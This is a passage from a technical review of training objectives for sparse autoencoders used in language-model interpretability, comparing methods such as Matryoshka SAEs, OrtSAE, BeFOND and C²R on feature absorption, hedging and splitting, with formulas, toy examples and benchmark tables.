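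Better reconstruction and more repeatable latents barely improved concept detection. Delisle and Tan trained probes on 20 latents for four text-classification tasks, and average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model. Written descriptions predicted the most important latents better in five of the eight models tested and slightly better in a sixth, but worse in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Gains were larger in a steering test. In Pythia-1.4B, changing five of the top-ranked latents switched the model between "is" and "are" as intended 37.5% of the time after removal, compared with never for the standard SAE.

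Massive activations are unlikely to explain the absorption described earlier. Researchers measured much of it in Gemma Scope SAEs, which leave only slightly more of the content unexplained than of the total, and the Gemma 2 models did not have the problem with unrepeatable top latents. Normalising each activation or leaving out extreme tokens can also prevent the distortion. Leaving out the first token lowers the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

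### Preserving what a probe can read

Researchers often fit linear probes to activations. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves with a small example that two SAEs with the same squared error and L0 can differ in which probes still work on their reconstructions. "Decoder" in the title means such a probe, not the SAE's decoder.

Stack $n$ activations as the rows of a matrix $X$, and let $y$ hold a label for each. Ridge regression fits a linear probe with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, and its predictions are $K_X\, y$, with

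$$K_X = X\big(X^{\top}X + n\lambda I\big)^{-1}X^{\top}$$

Suppose two inputs have activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and $\lambda = 0.5$. One SAE reconstructs the first activation as $(1.5, 0)$ and the second exactly. Another SAE reconstructs the first exactly and the second as $(0, 1.5)$. Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one latent per input.

Suppose we fit a probe to pick out the first input, with labels 1 and 0. On the original activations, it predicts 0.5 for that input because the penalty shrinks its weights. It predicts 0.69 on the first SAE's reconstructions and 0.5 on the second's. For a probe that picks out the second input, the results for the two SAEs are reversed. The two SAEs have the same squared error and L0, even though each preserves a probe that the other distorts.

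Deshpande adds a term that compares the probes' predictions directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, \frac{\|X - \hat{X}\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2} + \gamma\, \frac{\|(K_X - K_{\hat{X}})\,Y\|_F^2}{\|K_X\, Y\|_F^2} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The columns of $Y$ are random labels, so the term covers probes in general and needs no labelled concepts. The loss must still include the ordinary error because rotating every activation in the same way leaves $K_X$ unchanged. Refitted probes would work just as well on the rotated activations, but the model's own layers could not use them.

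The added term weights directions less unequally than squared error does. Suppose the reconstruction may use only a limited number of dimensions, so it has to leave some directions out. Omitting a direction with variance $v$ costs $v$ under squared error and $\big(v/(v+\lambda)\big)^2$ under the new term. For the directions with variances of 100 and 1 in the whitening example, and with $\lambda = 1$:

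| Loss | Cost of omitting variance 100 | Cost of omitting variance 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Probe term | 0.98 | 0.25 | 3.9 |
| Mahalanobis error | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The probe term still puts the high-variance direction first. If the only limit were on the number of dimensions, it would keep the same directions as squared error, so it can select different ones only through the sparsity limit or other details of training. Using labels for tasks someone cares about, instead of random ones, can change the order. On synthetic data, this lowered the distortion of the chosen tasks by 25% without increasing squared error.

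On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Deshpande trained three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k = 32$. The new term reduced the distortion of probe predictions by 10.6–11.4% and the squared error very slightly, but made training steps take 21% longer. When the reconstructions replaced the activations, the KL divergence from the original output was 1–2.6% lower than with ordinary SAEs. But on a task where GPT-2 has to work out which of two named people receives something, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 points lower with the new term in all three pairs.

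The new term did not make the latents better at detecting concepts. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, probes limited to five latents scored 0.004 lower with the new term, on a scale where 1 is perfect, averaged over 60 families of concepts. The new objective preserves information in the reconstruction as a whole, where a concept can be easy to read even if its evidence is spread over many latents.

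Deshpande also tested a loss that measures the error after whitening, which is closer to true Mahalanobis error than the whitening experiment above. This loss increased the distortion of probe predictions by about 12%, but the SAEs were not matched on squared error, so the result is only weak evidence against whitening.

### BeFOND: a probabilistic loss and faster learning of rare features

A rare feature appears on few tokens, so it contributes little to the average loss and its latent receives few useful updates. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called BeFOND, in which each latent is either on or off. Instead of using an encoder, BeFOND makes repeated small adjustments to find the probability $r_i$ that latent $i$ is on for each activation.

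The loss is a variational free energy, a standard quantity in probabilistic modelling that trades off explaining the data against departing from prior expectations. Up to constants, it is

$$\mathcal{F} = \frac12 \sum_m \left(\frac{E_m}{s_m} + \ln s_m\right) + \beta \sum_i \left[ r_i \ln\frac{r_i}{\pi_i} + (1-r_i)\ln\frac{1-r_i}{1-\pi_i} \right]$$

Here $E_m$ is the expected squared error in coordinate $m$ of the activation, $s_m$ is a learned noise level for that coordinate, and $\pi_i$ is how often latent $i$ is on. The second sum encourages sparsity, since turning on a latent that is usually off incurs a larger penalty.

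The first sum is a squared error with learned weights. Averaged over the data, it is lowest when each $s_m$ equals the average squared error $E_m$ in its coordinate, and each coordinate then contributes $\tfrac12 \ln E_m$ plus a constant. Cutting $E_m$ by 10% therefore lowers the loss by the same amount in every coordinate, regardless of the coordinate's variance. This loss divides squared errors by the remaining average error, whereas whitening divides them by the variance of the data.

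The free energy still favours absorption in the earlier toy model, where a parent is present on 25% of inputs and its child on 5%, always with the parent. Both the faithful and the absorbing solution reconstruct the data exactly. If latents are on or off with near certainty and each $\pi_i$ matches its latent's actual rate, each latent adds, on average, the entropy of its rate to the free energy. These entropies total $0.562 + 0.199 = 0.761$ for the faithful solution, with rates of 25% and 5%, and $0.500 + 0.199 = 0.699$ for the absorbing solution, with rates of 20% and 5%. The faithful solution's total is higher because the prior treats the latents as independent, so the total is not reduced by the fact that the child implies the parent.

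BeFOND's treatment of rare features comes from its update rule. Suppose a latent is on for a fraction $\rho$ of inputs and its decoder direction $d$ should move to $d^*$. Ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves it at the speed on the left below, and BeFOND at the speed on the right:

$$\dot{d} = -\eta\,\rho\,(d - d^*), \qquad \dot{d} = -\eta\,(d - d^*)$$

The second rule comes from Fisher preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how much a change in the parameters alters the model's probability distribution. Under ordinary gradient descent, a feature that is active on one token in 100,000 takes 10,000 times as long to learn as a feature that is active on one token in ten. With preconditioning, both take the same time to learn, provided the prior's statistics match those of the inferred latents.

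Adam, the optimiser that most SAE training uses, already removes part of the difference in learning speed between common and rare features. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i$, the slowest of 16,384 features takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn as the fastest under ordinary gradient descent. In a simplified analysis of Adam, it takes at least 128 times as long.

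Both rules end at the same $d^*$. Preconditioning changes how quickly training approaches the minimum of the loss, but not where that minimum is. It can help a rare feature whose latent learns too slowly, but it cannot reverse the allocation in the splitting example, where the loss is lower when a common circular feature gets 40 latents than when one of those latents goes to a rare feature instead.

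Vafaii and colleagues found that on synthetic data with 16,384 known features, BeFOND was better than BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs at recovering the feature directions and at detecting the rarest quarter of the features. They also trained BeFOND and the standard designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 50 million tokens, and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs, which had trained on 8 billion. The table gives results for SAEs with about 524,000 latents. The middle column shows the best of the standard designs trained on 50 million tokens.

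| Measure | BeFOND | Best standard design | Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.789 | 0.774 (Matryoshka) | 0.774 |
| RAVEL | 0.827 | 0.748 (BatchTopK) | 0.756 |

BeFOND's clearest advantage is on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact about a subject can be changed without altering others. Vafaii and colleagues emphasise that BeFOND beat Gemma Scope with 160 times less data, but the standard designs in the middle column nearly matched Gemma Scope with the same amount of data as BeFOND. All the SAEs they trained themselves used whitened activations, while Gemma Scope kept its original preprocessing. Whitening may therefore partly explain why less data was enough, or 8 billion tokens may be more than these tests require.

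The new loss is probably not the main reason for the gains. A related method that also infers its latents step by step under a probabilistic loss, but trains its decoder with Adam, scored below the standard designs, with only 0.751 on sparse probing and 0.685 on RAVEL. BeFOND also differs from ordinary SAEs in how it infers its latents. An ordinary encoder judges each latent from a single projection of the activation, aside from any competition between latents for a limited number of active places. In BeFOND, a latent that accounts for part of the activation lowers the evidence for other latents that overlap with it. When Vafaii and colleagues removed this interaction on synthetic data, the method recovered features less well as their directions overlapped more. BeFOND adjusts its latents repeatedly, which makes it slower than an ordinary SAE. Its main results on Gemma do not include absorption.

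## Adding terms that counter absorption and splitting

Absorption can occur without leaving any reconstruction error, so reweighting the error can't always correct it. Several methods instead keep squared error and add a term that rises when an SAE absorbs or splits features. In an experiment on a single model, three of these methods cut absorption by 57–81% with little harm to the model's predictions. The most effective of the three, the Matryoshka SAE, probably also increases hedging.

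### Nested reconstructions

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put an SAE's latents in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, does this at several sizes $m_1 < \dots < m_n$, the last of which is the full width. The loss adds up the squared errors:

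$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m} z_i\, d_i$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the usual small term that revives dead latents. The encoder runs only once, so a latent has the same activation at every level.

The earlier toy model shows why nesting counters absorption. The parent appears alone on 20% of inputs and with its child on 5%. If the inner level contains only the parent's latent, it cannot represent the child on inputs with both. Its squared error on those inputs is 1 if the parent's latent fires and 2 if absorption stops it from firing. Absorption adds $0.05 \times (2 - 1) = 0.05$ to the loss, although the full-width reconstruction is exact in both cases. Under an L1 penalty at both levels, complete absorption reduces the penalty by $0.079\lambda$, so it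 lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.63, whereas without nesting it does so for any positive $\lambda$.

The unsquared distance would also discourage absorption here, by adding $0.05 \times (\sqrt{2} - 1) \approx 0.02$, so the protection comes from the nesting rather than the choice of distance. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by using more squared errors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that squared error causes it.

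The extra loss applies at every level that includes the parent's latent but not the child's. If there are five levels, with the parent's latent entering at the innermost and the child's at the outermost, the extra loss totals $4 \times 0.05 = 0.20$. But if both latents enter at the same level, every reconstruction includes both or neither, so the loss doesn't discourage absorption. Drawing new level sizes at random for each batch would eventually place any two latents at different levels. Bussmann and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 2B and found slightly worse results on sparse probing and on removing spurious correlations, so their main experiments on that model use fixed sizes.

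In a toy model with a tree of 20 features, the Matryoshka SAE kept parent latents active alongside their children, while an ordinary SAE showed absorption. In a small language model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on Lily or Sue, because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had specific latents for both names, but its latent for female names had no such gaps.

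The main test used SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The Matryoshka SAE had smaller dictionaries nested at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. Matryoshka SAEs also beat BatchTopK at every L0 tested on 35 sparse probing tasks, where each probe used only the single best latent.

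The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance at this L0, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. Bussmann and colleagues expected some loss, since absorption lets an SAE reconstruct more with the same number of latents. At higher L0, the Matryoshka SAE's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions about as little as those of other designs. Training with five levels took about 50% longer.

Bussmann and colleagues got less encouraging results on models trained only on chess or Othello. Researchers know many of the features an SAE should find in these models, such as which piece is on a square. Matryoshka SAEs recovered these features no better than four other designs, and slightly worse at high L0. The models are small, with only 512 numbers per activation in the chess model, and Bussmann and colleagues give more weight to the Gemma results.

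Google later used a Matryoshka loss alongside the sparsity penalty in its Gemma Scope 2 SAEs (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026).

### Hedging in the inner levels

An inner level with 2,048 latents is in effect a narrow SAE, so its latents tend to hedge. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore argue that Matryoshka SAEs trade absorption for hedging. They also noticed that the two faults push a parent's encoder in opposite directions. Hedging makes the parent's latent fire more strongly when the child is present, and absorption makes it fire more weakly. Their balanced Matryoshka SAE gives each level a weight $\beta_m$, so that the two effects can partly cancel:

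$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \beta_m \big( \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S_m \big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

$S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on the first $m$ latents, and is zero for TopK and BatchTopK. Equal weights give a standard Matryoshka SAE. Setting every weight except the outermost to zero gives an ordinary SAE.

They tested this on a parent that was active on 25% of inputs, with three children that each appeared in 15% of those cases. The SAE had four latents and one inner level, which contained only the parent's latent and whose loss had weight $\beta$. With $\beta = 0$, the SAE showed absorption, and when only the inner loss trained the parent's latent, that latent hedged. With $\beta = 0.25$, the result was nearly perfect. Every run started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows which weight preserves the right latents but doesn't test whether an SAE would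 find them.

No single weight suits every child, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose the parent's latent fires at strength 1 whenever the parent is present, and contains an amount $c$ of a child that appears in a fraction $p$ of those cases. At full width, the child's own latent can supply the rest when the child is present, but when it is absent the unwanted component leaves an error of $c^2$. Per appearance of the parent, the squared error at both levels is

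$$(1-p)\,c^2 + \beta\big[(1-p)\,c^2 + p\,(1-c)^2\big]$$

which is lowest at

$$c = \frac{\beta p}{1 - p + \beta}$$

For $p = 0.15$, this gives 0.08 with equal weights and 0.03 at $\beta = 0.25$, and more common children leak more. A similar calculation gives a degree of absorption of about $\lambda(1+\beta)/(2\beta)$ under a small L1 penalty, which does not depend on $p$. A weight that balances hedging and absorption for one child will therefore leave a more common child hedged and a rarer one absorbed.

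Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found this pattern when they gave the three children probabilities of 2%, 20% and 50%. The best compromise, $\beta = 0.17$, left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common. They suggest learning a separate balance for each latent, but have not tried it.

The experiments used BatchTopK SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with $k = 40$ and five levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The largest level had a weight of 1, and each smaller level's weight was that of the next larger level times a constant multiplier. A multiplier of 0.75 gives weights of 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, from smallest to largest level. Each multiplier was tested with ten seeds. With multipliers around 0.75, the SAEs did better than ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing, splitting and targeted probe perturbation,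 and absorption remained low.

Removing spurious correlations worked better at higher multipliers, which is puzzling because that test and targeted probe perturbation are meant to measure the same thing. Bussmann and colleagues had a similar result when they gave the inner levels less weight. Their SAEs harmed the model's predictions less, but absorbed more and were worse at removing spurious correlations, so the team kept equal weights. The best weights therefore depend on the intended use.

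### Reusing a core of latents

Two Matryoshka SAEs trained on the same activations may still learn different general latents. Martin-Linares and Ling, in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, look for a small core of latents that stay useful when training starts again. They repeat four steps:

1. Train a Matryoshka SAE in which the current core contributes to every reconstruction.
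2. Score each latent in the smallest reconstruction. On each token, multiply its activation by the slope of the language model's loss along its decoder direction, and take a high percentile of the absolute values.
3. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score.
4. Start a new SAE with these latents as its core. Copy and freeze their encoder directions, and reset everything else.

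The language model's loss is used only to select latents, and training still minimises the nested squared errors. After seven cycles on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the last two cores had 197 latents in common out of 65,536. A new SAE given these 197 encoder directions kept using them throughout training, but when it was given 197 random directions instead, their activity fell towards zero.

SAEs built on the distilled core scored better than standard Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and on RAVEL, but written descriptions predicted their latents much less well at the lowest L0. Freezing may explain the improvement in absorption, because a frozen encoder direction cannot tilt further away from a child feature. The core latents in the main experiments were also exempt from the limit on active latents. A control that counted them towards the limit showed similar trends, so the exemption is unlikely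 to be the main cause.

Finding the core takes seven extra training runs, although later SAEs can reuse it without repeating them. Success also depends on the sparsity limit, since Martin-Linares and Ling saw many latents carry over between cycles only at $k = 160$ and $k = 320$. These values lie on either side of the L0 of 200–250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated for the same layer, which modestly supports that estimate.

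### Penalising similar decoder directions

Absorption also leaves a trace in the decoder. When the parent and child features are perpendicular, complete absorption gives their latents' decoder directions a cosine similarity of 0.71. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add a penalty on such overlaps. At each training step they divide the latents at random into $K$ equal chunks $C_1, \dots, C_K$ and compute

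$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|C_k|} \sum_{i \in C_k} \Big( \max_{j \in C_k,\, j \ne i} \cos(d_i, d_j) \Big)^2$$

Each latent's penalty is the squared similarity to its closest neighbour in the same chunk of latents. The total loss is the usual loss plus 0.25 times the penalty. Comparing every pair among 65,536 latents would require about 2.1 billion similarity calculations per step, and splitting the latents into eight chunks reduces this to about 270 million. Computing the penalty only every fifth step, at five times the strength, worked equally well.

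They compared single SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70 on layer 20 of two models:

| Design | Gemma 2 2B: variance explained | Gemma 2 2B: absorption | Llama 3 8B: variance explained | Llama 3 8B: absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.220 | 0.769 | 0.148 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.015 | 0.722 | 0.022 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.095 | 0.762 | 0.070 |

OrtSAE cut absorption by slightly more than half, and by 65% at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Matryoshka SAEs cut it much further but left about 20% more variance unexplained than BatchTopK, while OrtSAE left 3–4% more.

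Korznikov and colleagues also report that 9% of OrtSAE's latents have no close match in a BatchTopK SAE, compared with 1.5% for BatchTopK, and conclude that the penalty uncovers new features. But dead latents could account for a large part of the 9%, because the penalty can push a dead latent away from all the others without affecting the reconstruction. In a later comparison by Jin and colleagues, 4.6% of OrtSAE's latents were dead, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK.

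The penalty also relies on features being nearly perpendicular. If the model's features overlap, as they did in the pentagon arrangement, the penalty moves latents away from the true directions. It should also do little about hedging, because a feature that leaks into a latent through hedging has no latent of its own for the penalty to compare.

Two related penalties penalize different overlaps. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds up the squared dot products of all pairs of decoder directions. This sum cannot reach zero when there are more latents than dimensions. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) pushes the encoder direction of each general latent to be perpendicular to the decoder directions of the others, mainly to avoid duplicates. This does not penalize the absorption described earlier, because the parent's encoder direction,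 $f_p - \delta f_c$, is perpendicular to the child's decoder direction, which is proportional to $f_c + \delta f_p$, for every $\delta$.

Comparing pairs can miss a latent that mixes many directions. An equal mixture of eight perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with each. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains a second, much smaller SAE to reconstruct the decoder directions of the first. If $\hat{d}_i$ is its reconstruction of $d_i$, the first SAE's loss gains a term proportional to the average of

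$$\exp\big(-\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2 / \sigma^2\big)$$

which is high for latents that are easy to build from shared parts.

On GPT-2 large, this lowered the average correlation between the firing of different latents by 7.5% and raised the squared error by 9.3%. In one case, a latent for "too" separated into one for "excessively" and one for "also". The score on a separate test of how closely the latents match their written descriptions rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But an SAE can also lower the correlation by absorbing more. In the toy model with a parent and child, the correlation between the two faithful latents is 0.40, because the child always appears with its parent, and complete absorption changes it to −0.11. Levinson does not report an absorption score.

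### Penalising inconsistent use across a batch

Jin and colleagues argue that ordinary sparsity pressure favours absorption because it acts on one input at a time. Their penalty, C²R, instead uses each latent's activations over a whole batch of 2,048 inputs. Let $Z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s activations in the batch, $j(i)$ the latent with the most similar decoder direction, and $\rho_i$ their cosine similarity, or zero if it is negative. With $M$ latents, the penalty is

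$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C}^2\text{R}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \rho_i^2 \big( \|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_{j(i)}\|_2 \big)$$

The norms are Euclidean and are taken over the inputs in the batch. To save time, the method searches for neighbours within random chunks of 8,192 latents and applies the penalty every fifth step, as OrtSAE can.

In a batch of 100 inputs from the toy model, 20 contain the parent alone and five contain both features. If neither latent absorbs, the parent's latent fires at 1 on 25 inputs and the child's fires at 1 on five, so the batch norms add up to $\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} = 7.24$. The table compares this with partial and complete absorption.

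| Degree of absorption $\delta$ | Total L1 | Sum of batch norms | $\rho^2$ | $\rho^2 \times$ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 7.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 28.6 | 7.07 | 0.1 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 27.1 | 7.63 | 0.5 | 3.82 |

Unlike the L1 norm, the sum of batch norms is higher for complete absorption than for no absorption. But as $\delta$ increases, the sum first falls, reaching its minimum at $\delta = 1/3$, so on its own it would encourage mild absorption. The factor $\rho^2$ prevents this in the toy model because it is zero for the faithful solution and rises with $\delta$.

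Jin and colleagues prove that the sum of batch norms rises with absorption once $\delta$ passes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{A/B} + 1}$$

where $A$ is the total squared activation of the parent on inputs without the child, and $B$ is the total squared activation of the child's own part. In the toy model $A/B = 4$, which gives the threshold of 1/3. They measured 4,555 pairs of latents in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, and 88.1% were above their threshold. The median ratio was about 82, for which the threshold is only 0.10.

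With the factor $\rho^2$ removed, absorption stayed low, but the reconstructions damaged the model's output far more. The factor also makes C²R partly an orthogonality penalty that is larger for latents that fire often or strongly.

They compared the methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at $k = 100$, with five seeds each. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The KL score is 1 if the reconstruction leaves the model's output unchanged and 0 if it changes the output as much as zeroing the activation does.

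| Design | KL score | Absorption | Latents per first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.9621 ± 0.0006 | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 |
| Matryoshka | 0.9597 ± 0.0008 | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 |
| OrtSAE | 0.9615 ± 0.0006 | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 |
| C²R | 0.9628 ± 0.0004 | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 |

C²R cut absorption by about two thirds without lowering the KL score. Its advantage over OrtSAE is within the uncertainty, and Matryoshka SAEs absorbed less than both. The evidence on splitting is weak, because the difference between 1.10 and 1.04 latents per letter is only one or two latents over the alphabet, and the intervals overlap. On Qwen3-8B, all four designs had the same splitting score.

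Jin and colleagues rule out Matryoshka SAEs for failing to preserve reconstruction, but a drop in KL score from 0.9621 to 0.9597 means only about 6% more KL divergence. They do not report variance explained for any design. In its own tests, OrtSAE explained somewhat less variance while its KL score stayed level, so C²R may also explain less variance without a drop in its KL score.

Doubling the penalty's strength from the chosen value lowered absorption from 0.059 to 0.043 in a single run, but the KL score fell to 0.952. C²R also works with other designs, and reduced absorption from 0.268 to 0.075 in a TopK SAE.

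Another option is to change the training text. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) does this to disrupt patterns of words that occur together and reports less absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

### The methods compared

Only the numbers marked with an asterisk can be ranked against each other, because they come from the same experiment, the five-seed comparison on Gemma 2 2B. The balanced and distilled Matryoshka results come from the same layer of that model, but their SAEs differ in width, number of active latents or training data. The MetaSAE figures are for GPT-2 large and use a different measure.

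| Method | Term added or changed | Failure targeted | Measured effect | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Squared error at each nested size | Absorption, splitting | Absorption 0.191 → 0.036* | KL score 0.962 → 0.960*; about 50% more training time |
| OrtSAE | Squared similarity to the nearest decoder direction | Absorption, mixed latents | Absorption 0.191 → 0.082* | Slightly less variance explained; more dead latents |
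| C²R | Batch norms of latents with similar decoder directions | Absorption, splitting | Absorption 0.191 → 0.066* | No loss in KL score*; variance explained unknown |
| Balanced Matryoshka | A weight for each nested size | Hedging and absorption together | Better probing and splitting than equal weights | Weights to tune; worse at removing spurious correlations |
| Distilled Matryoshka | A frozen core of encoder directions | Redundant and unrepeatable latents | Less absorption than standard Matryoshka | Seven extra training runs; poorer descriptions at low L0 |
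| MetaSAE penalty | A penalty on decoder directions that are easy to rebuild | Mixed latents | Correlation between latents down 7.5% | Squared error up 9.3% |

None of these comparisons measures hedging directly, though it is the failure that Matryoshka SAEs are most likely to make worse. Measuring hedging degree in the four designs from the five-seed experiment would show how much of the Matryoshka SAE's lead on absorption comes with more hedging.

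## Testing whether a new objective works

A new objective can reduce one failure while making another worse, or look better only because it changes how many latents fire. Synthetic data is a good place to start because its true features are known. An objective that does well there still has to outperform squared error on a real language model. That comparison should keep everything else matched and use measures that can detect the failure being studied.

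### Synthetic data with known features

Many of the toy models described earlier had 50 features or fewer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a standard test with 16,384 features, whose directions are nearly perpendicular unit vectors in 768 dimensions. Their program generates each activation in four steps:

1. Draw a random number for each feature from a normal distribution, with correlations between features.
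2. Turn a feature on if its number exceeds a threshold, which depends on how common the feature should be. A feature meant to be active on 40% of inputs needs a number above 0.25, and one meant for 0.05% of inputs needs a number above 3.29.
3. Turn off every child whose parent is off. If several children of the same parent are on, keep one at random.
4. Give each active feature a random strength, scale each child's strength by its parent's, and add up the features' directions and a fixed offset.

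About 34 features are active at a time. Of all the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees of parents and children. Each child's strength is scaled by its parent's, so the ratio between the two varies only with the child's own random draw. A latent that absorbs the parent therefore makes smaller errors than it would if the two strengths were independent, which makes this a hard test for absorption.

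The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, which is fewer than the number of features, because the same is probably true of SAEs for language models. One score pairs each latent with a different feature and averages the cosine similarities between their directions. Another treats each latent as a detector for the feature it most resembles and computes its F1 score. The benchmark also records variance explained, dead latents and how many latents duplicate one another's features.

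Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs matched and detected features best, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, although they reconstructed poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed about equally. In every design, a higher L0 led to fewer missed cases and more false alarms, as in SAEs for language models. Supervised linear probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The features in this data are exact linear directions, so the SAEs' lower scores come from the SAEs and their training.

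The benchmark also reproduces signs of hedging. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations between features, most designs explained more variance but detected features slightly less well. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, failed in a different way. They explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. With fewer dimensions, and so more overlap between features, they explained even more variance and recovered features less well, because they had learned to use chance overlaps to reduce the squared error.

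*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a wider gap between reconstruction and recovery. Its data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, and the SAEs had the correct width and L0. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of them in one of two versions of the data. Matryoshka SAEs may have done so much worse here than on SynthSAEBench because features overlap more in 100 dimensions than in 768.

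Shi and colleagues point out that tests on synthetic data show feature recovery only for the chosen generator. In SynthSAEBench, for instance, plain L1 SAEs matched feature directions best when the features varied widely in strength. The benchmark also has no feature manifolds, so it cannot test for splitting in which many latents tile one curved feature.

The standard scores combine several failures, but we can separate them if we know the true features. To measure absorption, we can compare how often a parent feature's latent fires when the parent is alone and when a child feature is also present. To detect hedging, we can check whether each latent's decoder direction includes features that have no latent of their own. Some hedging is almost unavoidable with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Repeating the test with 16,384 latents removes this shortage, so the remaining absorption is easier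 to attribute to sparsity pressure.

### A fair comparison on a language model

An objective that does well on synthetic data should next be compared with squared error on a language model's activations. Both autoencoders should have the same width, L0, training tokens, data order and treatment of dead latents.

Width affects the failures directly. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption worsened in every design as they widened SAEs from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. But hedging decreases as width grows.

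L0 affects most of the measures, so testing at a single L0 is not enough. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training both the new method and the baseline at several values between 20 and 200. Going higher makes sense for Gemma 2 2B, since the earlier estimate of the right L0 for layer 12 was about 200–250. An objective with a sparsity penalty will need a new coefficient to reach the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso automate this with a controller that raises the coefficient when a running average of L0 is above the target and lowers it when the average is below. Each adjustment is at most 0.03%, which keeps training stable.

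All the SAEs should also train on the same activations in the same order. Karvonen and colleagues did this by drawing shuffled activations from a buffer of 250,000. If the new objective requires whole texts in each batch, as end-to-end training does, the squared-error baseline must train on those batches too.

An SAE with 65,000 latents, half of them dead, is in effect a narrower SAE and may show less feature absorption for that reason alone. In SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs did worse at low L0 apparently because of dead latents, and computing a separate revival term for each nested level reduced the problem. The usual revival term trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed, and it measures the result by squared error. An SAE with a new distance may therefore still train partly on squared error, and the revival term's relative weight changes if the new loss has a different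 scale. A good report includes the number of live latents and the distance used in the revival term.

### Crossing the distance with the sparsity mechanism

If a new objective changes both the distance and the sparsity pressure, a matched comparison can show that it helps, but not why. A two-by-two design separates the two effects using four SAEs: one with squared error and the usual sparsity mechanism, one with only the distance changed, one with only the sparsity mechanism changed, and one with both changed.

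| Which SAEs show less of the failure | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| Both with the new distance | Squared error causes the failure |
| Both with the new sparsity mechanism | Sparsity pressure causes the failure |
| All three that differ from the standard SAE | The failure needs both causes, so removing either is enough |
| Only the one with both changes | Either cause can produce the failure alone |
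| None | The cause is elsewhere, perhaps in the width, or the changes or the measure are too weak |

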